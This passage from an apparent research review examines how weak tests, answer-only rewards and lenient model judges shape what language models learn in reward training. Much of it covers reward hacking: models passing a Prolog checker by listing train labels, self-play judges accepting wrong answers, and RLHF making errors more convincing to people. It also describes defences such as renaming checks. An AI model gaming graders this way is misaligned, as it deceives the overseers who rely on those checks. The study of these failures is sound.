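Zhang measured the effect of such gaps in a real test suite, MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and only the extra tests from the extended version in the other. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the measure and the largest acceptable loss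 for the main comparison.

The models trained on the stronger tests finished 0.20 points ahead on 292 separate problems. The statistical upper limit on their lead was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as acceptable. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points but did not measurably reduce the models' ability.

Many of the extra rewards went to faulty programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.57 percent had real bugs. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or inputs that the exercise did not allow. The 47.57 percent figure counts every program equally, so a few exercises with many failures influence it heavily. The share with real bugs was 81 percent when averaged by exercise.

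These programs made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, which is no clear increase. The share should have grown if the models had learned to exploit the weak tests. In the exercise that produced the most real bugs, all 55 buggy programs were different, so the model was not repeating one trick.

Zhang then checked whether the models made these errors before training. For 11 recurring errors in three model families, Zhang sampled new programs from the models as they were before this training and kept those that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. In 9 of the 11 cases, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also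 showed no growth, although a modest increase in one of them could easily have gone undetected.

The small difference in ability is limited evidence that weak tests do little harm, because neither version of training raised accuracy much. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on the others. The upper limit of 0.75 points is about a third of the average gain, so the weak tests could have prevented a substantial part of the possible improvement.

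Zhang also looked separately at test problems whose original tests had gaps. On these problems, the models trained on weak tests scored 1.60 points lower. But Zhang did not preregister this analysis, and a second model family showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

### Why did weak tests do so little harm?

The main reason is probably that no single shortcut worked on every exercise in Zhang's experiments. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, one near-miss rule or key word earned reward on every question, so what a model learned on one sum also earned reward on the next. In Zhang's, a program that exploits a gap in one exercise's tests usually doesn't work in another. The gaps were also concentrated in 77 exercises, which Zhang identified before training as having tests that let wrong programs through. In those exercises, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed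 the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent in the rest, so the weak tests still favoured correct programs in most of the training set.

The errors also differ in how easily a model can trigger them by chance. A near miss takes only an arithmetic slip, which untrained models often make. Other injected errors were harder to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues' grader accepted any response of a certain length, it usually accepted less than 30 percent of wrong answers throughout training, and learning was only delayed. The effect was worse when the accepted length was close to that of a normal answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so rewarding it did no harm.

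Models also had much more accuracy to lose in the arithmetic task, where exact grading raised it by 65 to 77 points. Model size and training length explain less of the difference. Zhang's main model was almost as large as Egashira and colleagues' smaller one, and near-miss credit saturated within 50 steps, while Zhang trained for 400. The injected errors also had similar effects on OLMo3-32B. Still, the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might also find general ways to exploit natural gaps.

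Two studies of larger coding models give mixed evidence. Both trained models to fix problems in real software, where the tests that accompany a fix can also accept wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) added tests that caught a quarter of the wrongly accepted fixes, then used the new tests to train a model with 9 billion weights. Training reward on the affected tasks fell by 13 points. But a model trained without the new tests lost about as much reward when they were used to score its fixes. As in Zhang's experiment, the new tests changed the score far more than they changed the model.

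Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, checked 17,861 tasks and found that a plausible wrong fix earned full reward in 5,351 of them, or 30 percent. Strengthening the weak tests before training Qwen3.5-4B improved its performance on separate problems, even though it appeared to master fewer of its training tasks. The model also learned with weak tests, improving from 47.4 to 62.0 percent on a standard benchmark when trained on one of the original task collections with its tests unchanged. Qwen3.5-4B had far more to gain from training than Zhang's model did, which may be why better tests made a visible difference.

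## What is learned when the answer is checked but the method is not?

Near-miss credit and weak tests reward wrong answers, but even a grader that accepts only right answers can reward a poor method. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied this on two problems with well-known algorithms, where a program can check both the final number and the choice of items that produced it.

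### Scheduling and subsequences

In activity scheduling, the model has to choose as many activities as possible without overlaps. The standard algorithm sorts the activities by end time. It then goes through them in that order and takes each one that doesn't overlap with the last one it took. In one example with five activities, it proceeds like this:

| Activity | Start | End | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
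| 5 | 04:48 | 06:14 | take |
| 1 | 06:09 | 07:24 | skip, because it starts before 5 ends |
| 2 | 07:13 | 08:23 | take |
| 3 | 07:29 | 09:28 | skip, because it starts before 2 ends |
| 4 | 08:24 | 10:18 | take |

The right sequence is 5, 2, 4, and the final number is 3.

The other problem is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The model picks as many numbers as it can, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. The best choice from the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606 is the last three numbers, in rows 3, 4 and 5. An algorithm can work down the list and calculate the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends at each row. Here the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

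Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 problems of each kind with 5 to 16 rows, and kept only problems with a single best solution. The test problems differed in length from the training problems, but they don't report the test lengths, so it is unclear whether the test problems were longer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, for 120 updates with GRPO and no KL penalty. Half of the prompts included a hint describing the algorithm, but the hint made no significant difference to test results.

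### Five rewards

The prompt asked for the chosen rows first and then for their number. The researchers compared five rewards:

- **Answer only.** The reward is 1 if the number is right and 0 otherwise. The rows don't count.
- **Answer plus format.** A right number earns 0.9. A response with a marked-off reasoning section and a complete answer in the required form earns another 0.1. The researchers used this reward only for subsequences.
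- **Exact sequence.** The reward is 1 if the rows match the best solution exactly.
- **Prefix credit.** The reward is the fraction of the right sequence that the model gives before its first mistake, minus 0.1 if its sequence has the wrong length. If the right sequence is 5, 2, 4, then 5, 2, 3 earns 0.67 and 5, 2 earns 0.57.
- **Sorting step.** In scheduling, the reward is 1 if the response contains all the activities in the right order of end time. The schedule itself doesn't count.

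The length alone is easy to guess. Of the 120 ways to order five different numbers, 44 have a single longest increasing subsequence, and in 27 of those its length is three. A model that always answered 3 would get 61 percent of five-number problems right without using the numbers. For lists of six to eight numbers, the best fixed answer is right about half the time. Guessing the rows is harder, since there are ten ways to choose three rows out of five.

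### Right numbers with wrong sequences

For each test problem, Alam and Rastogi sampled 256 responses and took the most common number and the most common sequence. The table gives the percentage of problems on which these were right.

| Training reward | Scheduling, number | Scheduling, sequence | Subsequence, number | Subsequence, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68 | 34 | 58 | 8 |
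| Exact sequence | 74 | 72 | 63 | 42 |
| Prefix credit | 75 | 71 | 70 | 40 |

On subsequence problems, answer-only and exact-sequence training look similar if we check only the number. After answer-only training, the number is right on 58 percent of problems and the sequence on 8 percent, compared with 63 and 42 percent after exact-sequence training. With answer-only training, at least 50 of the 58 points come from problems where the most common sequence was wrong. A guess based on the length of the list could account for much of the 58 percent.

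Wrong rows suggest guessing, because the required format puts the rows before the number, and a model that had found the right subsequence would probably have listed it. The evidence is not conclusive, since answer-only training doesn't reward listing the rows carefully.

The scheduling results were different. Before training, the model's most common number was right on about 24 percent of problems and its most common sequence on 0.4 percent. Answer-only training raised the sequence figure to 34 percent even though the sequence earned no reward, so checking only the number can improve the method too. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu et al.) reports a similar result for problems about probabilities. Reward training improved how models summed over unknown variables and reduced their calculation errors, but only in models that were competent enough to begin with.

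The exact-sequence reward is an outcome reward, since it does not depend on how the model found the rows. It works better here because fewer methods can earn it. Prefix credit did about as well, although it also rewards partly right sequences. Under prefix credit, a near miss always earns less than the right sequence, so the model still gains by correcting it, unlike the arithmetic models, which got full reward for near misses.

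Pass@k, a measure often used in the field, would have hidden most of these differences. It is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. With 256 samples, the untrained model already scored close to 100 percent on the scheduling number, because the number is small enough that 256 attempts cover most of the possibilities. On the scheduling sequence, the untrained model scored 14 percent, and answer-only training raised this to 64 percent.

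The researchers repeated the answer-only runs with Llama-3.1-8B. It was more accurate on both tasks, but the differences between the trained and untrained versions followed much the same pattern.

### The working disappears

In the subsequence task, the model rewarded only for its final answer stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave just a short answer. It also began to give nearly the same answer every time, so taking many samples no longer helped much.

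A likely reason is that a heuristic gave the right answer more often than an algorithm carried out with occasional mistakes. A 16-row problem needs up to 120 comparisons between rows. If the model makes one mistake per hundred comparisons, it gets them all right only about 30 percent of the time, which is probably worse than a good guess. The estimate is rough, because not every mistake changes the answer. The response limit may have added to the problem, because a response longer than 2,048 tokens was cut off before it reached an answer and received no reward.

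The format bonus kept the responses about as long as before training. The bonus was only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the right number, but GRPO can magnify its effect. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and four have the required format, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are 1 and −1. These advantages are as large as those for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group.

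The longer responses did not make the model more accurate. Almost all contained Python code, compared with 35.1 percent before training, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the model probably used similar heuristics before and after training, and that the main difference was in how it wrote. This run also had a higher limit of 7,680 tokens, so lack of space does not fully explain the poor results.

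### Can simple features reveal the heuristic?

Alam and Rastogi also tried to find out which rule the subsequence model was using. They calculated a few dozen features of each list and trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the language model's numerical answer from them. If simple features predict the answers well, the language model may be using a simple rule.

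The difficulty is that some of the features are close to the right answer. Two come from a search that goes down the list and keeps only the best two or three partial subsequences. On lists this short, that search should often find the right length.

Others come from patience sorting, a fast algorithm for the same problem. For each length, it keeps the smallest number that can end an increasing subsequence of that length. In the example, this record changes as follows:

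1. 797 gives the record 797.
2. 476 replaces 797, and 335 then replaces 476.
3. 452 is larger than 335, so the record becomes 335, 452.
4. 606 extends it to 335, 452, 606.

The record now has three entries, which is the right answer. The researchers left out the number of entries to avoid giving the answer away, and used only the entries' mean, spread and slope. But these can still reveal it. If *L* entries are evenly spaced, then

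*L* = √(1 + 12 × (standard deviation / slope)²)

The entries in the example have a standard deviation of 111.0 and rise by an average of 135.5 per step. The formula gives 3.01, although the spacing is uneven. A random forest doesn't contain this formula, but it can learn an approximation of it.

The same features would therefore also predict the answers of a model that solved every problem correctly, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model uses a heuristic. Problems on which a suspected heuristic and the algorithm give different answers would be more informative. One of the features, for instance, counts how often a number is higher than all the numbers before it. That count is 1 in the example, where the right answer is 3. If the model answered 1 on many such lists, that would be good evidence that it uses that heuristic. In this study, the mismatch between numbers and sequences is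 still better evidence than the good fit.

### Rewarding only the sort

Scheduling responses often begin with what looks like a list of the activities sorted by end time. Since sorting is the first step of the algorithm, Alam and Rastogi checked whether these lists were sorted correctly. They could extract a list from more than 84 percent of the trained models' responses. After exact-sequence training, 2.0 percent of responses had a fully correct order, up from 0.1 percent before training. Yet the schedule the model gave most often was right on 72 percent of problems.

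The researchers conclude that the sorted list doesn't reliably determine the schedule. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses an algorithm, because a wrong order can still produce the right schedule. If the model in the example swaps activities 1 and 2 and goes through 5, 2, 1, 3, 4, it still ends up with 5, 2, 4. It could also skip the full sort and repeatedly pick the activity that ends first among those that still fit. The longest correct stretch of the order grew from an average of 24 percent of the list to 52 percent, so sorting improved along with the schedules.

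The researchers then rewarded only the sorting step. Accuracy on both the number and the sequence fell to almost zero because the model wrote out the sorted list and stopped. When they combined the sorting reward with the answer and sequence rewards, the model did only as well as with the sequence reward alone.

The damage became harder to reverse the longer models trained on the sorting reward before switching to the answer-only reward. When that first phase was long, they no longer learned to solve even the training problems.

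The equations for competing strategies would predict this. Once the model almost never gives a schedule, nearly every group of eight responses has no right answer, so all the advantages in that group are zero. Each update used 2,048 responses, so if only one response in 100,000 contains a right answer, one appears about every 49 updates, and training has almost nothing to reinforce.

The experiment is direct evidence that an early reward can entrench a behaviour that a better reward then fails to remove. But this is one small study, and the entrenched behaviour was an unfinished algorithm, which received no reward after the switch. A heuristic that is often right would still get rewarded, so rewards within groups would still differ and the model could learn from those differences. A closer test of whether heuristics become entrenched would switch the model that had learned to guess subsequence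 lengths to the exact-sequence reward.

### Lists in place of rules

In scheduling and subsequence problems, a grader can at least compare the rows against a unique solution, but not when many answers are equally good, as when Helff and colleagues asked models for a rule that explains which toy trains go east.

The tasks come from *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a program that generates such puzzles. The program chooses a hidden rule, generates trains with random properties, such as the colour and length of each car, and labels each train eastbound or westbound according to the rule. The easiest of the 20 levels has two trains and the hardest has 32, and half the trains in every puzzle are eastbound. The model's task is to write the shortest rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, in Prolog, a programming language for logic.

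A correct rule can be written in many ways, so comparing the text of the model's rule with the hidden rule would reject some correct answers. The checker instead runs the model's rule and tests whether it classifies every train in the task correctly. Helff and colleagues described this checker as perfect in 2025, but in 2026 they found that models could pass it without giving a rule.

Suppose train0 has a red car, car0, and goes east, while train1 has a blue car, car1, and goes west. The intended answer is

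`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

The rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also answer `eastbound(train0).`, which repeats the label. The checker accepts both answers because both classify the two trains correctly.

The researchers detect such answers by changing the names after the model has answered. In this example, train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1, train1 becomes t2 and car1 becomes c2, while colours and other properties stay the same. They then run the same answer on the renamed trains:

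| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train with a red car goes east | passes | passes |
| train0 goes east | passes | fails |
| A train that contains car0 goes east | passes | fails |
| A train with a blue car goes east | fails | fails |

An answer that passes with the original names and fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The third answer has the form of a rule but identifies a train by the name of its car. GPT-5 gave one such answer, which named one car after another. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to hide the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires a rule with a condition, and naming cars is an easy way to supply one.

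A list of examples can't be used to predict anything about a new train, whereas rough estimation in arithmetic still gives an answer to a new problem. But the habit of listing examples works on every puzzle this checker grades, while exploiting a gap in the tests for one programming exercise works only on that exercise.

### Difficulty and effort

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 50 at each level, with one attempt per puzzle. The table below shows the number of shortcuts. The last column gives the percentage of puzzles in the hardest quarter for which the model found a rule that passed both checks.

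| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Real rules, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

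On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, the original checker would have ranked GPT-5 Nano above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 found far more real rules. GPT-5 Nano found real rules for 3 percent of these puzzles and gave shortcuts for another 74 percent, so it would have scored about 77 percent. GPT-5 would have scored about 50 percent.

Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles. Across all the models, there were 41 shortcuts at levels 1 to 10 and 459 at levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 Nano accounts for most of them, but the contrast is even greater without it, with 4 at the lower levels and 128 at the higher ones.

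A grader that accepts lists would produce this pattern during training, because a list earns full reward however hard the puzzle is. Suppose the model finds a real rule in 95 percent of its attempts at an easy puzzle and 5 percent of its attempts at a hard one. Switching to lists then gains 5 percentage points of reward on the easy puzzle and 95 on the hard one. Training would therefore favour lists 19 times as strongly on the hard puzzle, at least while the two strategies compete separately at each level of difficulty.

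The effect of effort is less clear. GPT-5 Mini gave 0, 32 and 83 shortcuts at low, medium and high effort, and Helff and colleagues suggest that extra computation may go into finding ways around the checker. But the same model also found many more real rules at high effort. The counts for other models don't rise steadily. In AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a larger table from the group behind the study, GPT-5 Nano gave 70, 368 and 325 shortcuts at the three settings, and GPT-OSS 120B gave 4, 57 and 11.

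### Is reward training the cause?

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts in models that they class as trained with RLVR, but none in those they class as trained without it. The comparison is weakened because the classification of OpenAI's models is a presumption about their training. The two groups also differ in how they approach a puzzle, since the models classed as trained without RLVR include GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which don't write long reasoning before they answer.

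The Ministral models were meant to fill this gap, as reasoning models trained without RLVR. But *Ministral 3* (2026), the developers' report, describes training the reasoning versions with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. If this counts as RLVR, the Ministral results are evidence that RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts.

The larger table also makes it implausible that RLVR alone separates the models that take shortcuts from those that don't. Of its 56 entries, some of which are for the same model at different effort settings, 30 show no shortcuts. Many of those 30 are for reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which found real rules for 80.8 percent of the puzzles. OpenAI's models account for 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts in the table, yet GPT-5.4 Mini gave none. The difference may be that some models trained on tasks with a grader that accepted lists, but shortcut counts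 from finished models can't show this.

The two OLMo models are a closer comparison because OLMo-3.1 32B had the same training as OLMo-3 32B, only with more RLVR. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13. This is consistent with longer reward training bringing out shortcuts, but 13 in 1,000 puzzles is a small number.

The best evidence comes from two training runs that differed only in the grader. Helff and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model that had not yet gone through RLVR and trained it on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One run based the reward on the original checker, and the other based it on the check with new names. In both runs, the researchers recorded the score from 0 to 10 that each checker would have given.

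With the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the score with the original names kept rising while the score with the new names levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. If each response earned either 0 or 10, about a third of the responses were shortcuts by then. In the run that rewarded only answers that still passed after renaming, the gap stayed close to zero.

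In this set-up, the grader determined whether shortcuts spread. The evidence is one pair of runs with one small model on one family of puzzles, so it doesn't establish how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Lists took about 250 steps to become common enough to matter, so a shorter experiment would have found no difference between the graders. The score with the new names stopped rising but did not collapse. The model may therefore have used lists mostly on puzzles it couldn't solve, and this may have kept it from learning more real rules.

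### What renaming can't detect

The renaming check takes little effort to add because a program can change the names automatically. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a web tool for running the test, the puzzle dataset now includes both checkers.

However, the check only catches answers that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by its properties, saying that a train goes east if it has a short red car with a railing, or a long green car with a full wall, and so on. As long as no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, this answer passes with both the old and new names, even though it is still a list of examples. A model with a zero in the shortcut column could therefore still be giving such answers.

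A stricter grader could test the answer on new trains. The program that generates the puzzles has the hidden rule, so it could label as many new trains as needed. But this grader would also reject some sensible answers. With only two trains, one red and short and the other blue and long, "red cars go east" and "short cars go east" fit equally well, and a model that reasons perfectly can still choose the wrong one. This is usually less likely in the harder puzzles, which have up to 32 trains and are where most of the shortcuts occurred.

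## What happens when a judge rewards answers that look right?

Programs checked the answers for schedules and train puzzles. Essays, proofs and explanations often can't be checked that way, so developers may ask a judge, either a person or a language model, whether an answer seems right. A judge without an answer key has to solve the problem or rely on an impression of the answer.

A checking program with a faulty rule accepts every answer that fits the rule, such as any number within 10 percent of the truth, while a judge's errors depend more on how the answer reads. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of language models as judges, describes preferences for longer, more detailed and more complete-looking answers, even when the additions aren't needed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), model judges preferred the more flattering response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about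 50 percent for people.

Judges also tend to accept too many answers. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models and found that, on average, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, 60 to 65 percent of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university mathematics, includes an algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the attempted proofs 0 out of 1, while nearly every leading model gave them 0.9.

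All eleven judges tested by Lin and colleagues made errors more often on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Part of this difference arises because the models being judged also get hard questions wrong more often, so a lenient judge makes more mistakes on those questions regardless of what it knows. Once the researchers controlled for whether the judged answer was right, the link between solving a question and judging it correctly was weak in 25 of 33 comparisons and moderate in the other eight. A judge may therefore be able to solve a problem and still accept a wrong answer to it.

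### A model that trains on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied what happens when such a judge supplies the reward. In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-4B both answered and judged grade-school mathematics problems, an arrangement called self-play. One round went like this:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
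3. Training made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers to the same question. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from such pairs instead of from GRPO's group averages.

Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning while it answered, which kept its accuracy near 20 percent and left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept. A separate exact-match check measured true accuracy but never influenced training. These are the results on 1,319 test questions, with averages over three runs for the trained model except in the last row, which comes from one run:

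| | Before self-play | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90 percent and accuracy remained roughly flat.

If *a* is the model's accuracy, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR)

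where FPR and TPR are again the fractions of wrong and right answers that the judge accepts. The gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, so a model that is usually right leaves little room for inflation. When Zhou allowed the model to reason before answering, its accuracy started at 83.6 percent and the gap after self-play was only 8.6 points.

Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, fell from 0.31 to 0.06 during the main experiment. Rad and colleagues' equations assume a fixed index, and at 0.31 they predict slow improvement. But the judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer far more often than others. As training makes the kinds it accepts more common, the index falls, even if the judge doesn't change.

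Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers. On 255 questions, Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted the wrong answer after self-play but had not all done so before. On 117 of these, none had accepted the earlier answer. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly structured and on average shorter than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, acceptance rose in three of five runs, and in those three the answers became longer. A simple length limit would therefore not have caught both the shorter and the longer answers.

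Requiring all three judges to agree helped only a little. In one run, the panel accepted 55 percent of the trained model's wrong answers, while judges with independent errors would have accepted 47 percent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found correlated errors among ten judges, with stronger correlations among the more accurate leading models. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges without becoming more accurate.

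In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the judge's reward with exact match and kept everything else the same. The inflation disappeared, which is good evidence that the judge's reward caused it. However, accuracy rose by only about 3 points. The model learned little in this set-up even with a perfect grader, so the flat accuracy in self-play is weak evidence that the judge prevented learning.

### Choosing the best of 16

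The gap can grow without any change to the model. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, judge them, and choose one it had accepted, if there was one. Hidden unit tests checked whether the chosen program worked.

With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate. With 16 programs to choose from, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

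Suppose the model can't solve a certain problem and the judge accepts 30 percent of its wrong programs. In 16 independent attempts, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7 percent. Selecting a program the judge accepts would then almost always turn up a wrong one, just as it would turn up correct programs if there were any. Training on the judge's score can also favor these wrong programs and make the model write more like them. A rising judge score is therefore not by itself evidence that the model has changed how it solves problems.

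### Strict and lenient instructions

Zhou also tested other judges on the same programs and unit tests, with either a strict or a more lenient instruction. When Llama-3.1-8B chose among 16 programs, its acceptance rate was 10.6 points below the true success rate under the strict wording and 72.2 points above it under the lenient wording. For Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 9.4 points below and 15.5 points above.

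Llama was a poor judge even with the strict wording. On single programs, it accepted 10 percent of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, compared with 97 percent and 92 percent with the lenient wording. Youden's index was 0.10 with the strict wording and 0.05 with the lenient wording, so the strict wording mostly made Llama accept fewer programs and hardly improved its ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

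Asking a judge a more specific question can help more than using a stricter tone. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three recent models judged explanations of why a request had been denied. They rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations as correct, and their ratings were little better than chance at identifying which ones would help someone get the request approved. When the researchers also asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would lead to approval, GPT-6 Luna's ratings ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one about 97 percent of the time, but Qwen3.8-27B's did so only 67 percent of the time.

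### Why must the judge solve the problem first?

Telling a judge to check an answer carefully may not stop it from accepting wrong ones. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers even when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. It accepted 1.2 percent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though the answer being judged was visible throughout.

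If the judge's own answer is independent of the one it is judging, it can only accept a wrong answer by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of them as a judge, which put the limit at about 7 percent. Its actual false positive rate was 71.9 percent, which means the answer it was shown influenced its supposedly independent check.

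For programs, writing a solution first helped only the larger judges. After selection from 16 programs, it reduced Qwen3-8B's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points but increased Qwen3-1.7B's from 58.8 to 63.7. The smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong, so it learned little from comparing a program with them. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that on a broad multiple-choice test, using their own answers as a reference improved judging only for models that got more than about half the questions right, though this threshold probably varies between tests.

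The mathematics result may also overstate how well a model can check itself. Zhou suppressed reasoning in the model that wrote the answers, while the judge could solve nearly all the problems. If the same model writes and judges with equal resources, most of its wrong answers will be on problems it also finds hard as a judge. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about medical images. When models solved a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79 percent of the time.

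When Zhou used the judge's independent answer as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics again stayed about the same.

### People as judges

An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), examined whether training for approval also makes errors harder for people to detect. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model usually learns to predict human judgments and then grades the language model's answers. In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

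For the story questions, the researchers compared a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments with a general one trained on ratings of chatbot responses. For programming, they approximated human checking with the two easiest unit tests. People then judged 250 examples per task, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. They could read the story or run the program.

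| | Story, task-specific reward | Story, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and seemed better supported. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that people wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the model misled people much less.

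Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was a realistic test. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer most questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it had little except the argument to base its score on. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human evaluators also work under constraints.

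Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it fell from about 52 to 50 percent. They then cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The full stories therefore made a large difference to what the model learned, but the other changes also affected the result.

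The rerun is strong evidence against treating the original story result as typical of RLHF. It doesn't overturn the measurements of human error, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also reran only one of the three set-ups. The programming task had a less severe version of the same problem, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Zhou's experiments support the broader claim that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but they used model judges and deliberately kept accuracy low.

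### Has the model lost a working procedure?

These experiments show approval rising faster than correctness, but they do not show a model losing an algorithm it had before. Zhou's model got about 20 percent right before and after self-play, and Wen and colleagues' model scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing on the story questions. Neither study examined how the models computed their answers.

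The results show how a judge can remove the incentive to learn an algorithm. In the earlier worked example, an algorithm competes with an initially more common heuristic. The algorithm takes about 24 time units to reach the same share as the heuristic when the judge's Youden's index is 0.31, and about 125 when it is 0.06. The calculation assumes the judge treats all wrong answers alike. If the heuristic's errors look more plausible than most, the algorithm's advantage is even smaller.

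Training can also change a model's answers while leaving its underlying ability almost intact. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B then refused to answer 98 percent of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before training. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had refused.

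Whether the effect of a grading error spread to new questions depended on the kind of error. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question alone. But when a grader favoured long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A convincing style could spread in the same way, because a model can use it on any question.

Recalling a capital is different from carrying out a procedure, so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms survive this kind of training. Researchers could investigate this with a similar test, letting Zhou's model reason again after self-play and comparing its accuracy on longer problems with the original model's under the same conditions.

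## Does reward training create shortcuts or select existing ones?

Yue and Vance's training taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse to name certain capitals, but the model could still name most of them afterward. Training had changed how often the model gave answers it could already produce. If the base model already takes a shortcut in some attempts, the reward might similarly make that shortcut more frequent. Training might instead create a shortcut that the base model never takes.

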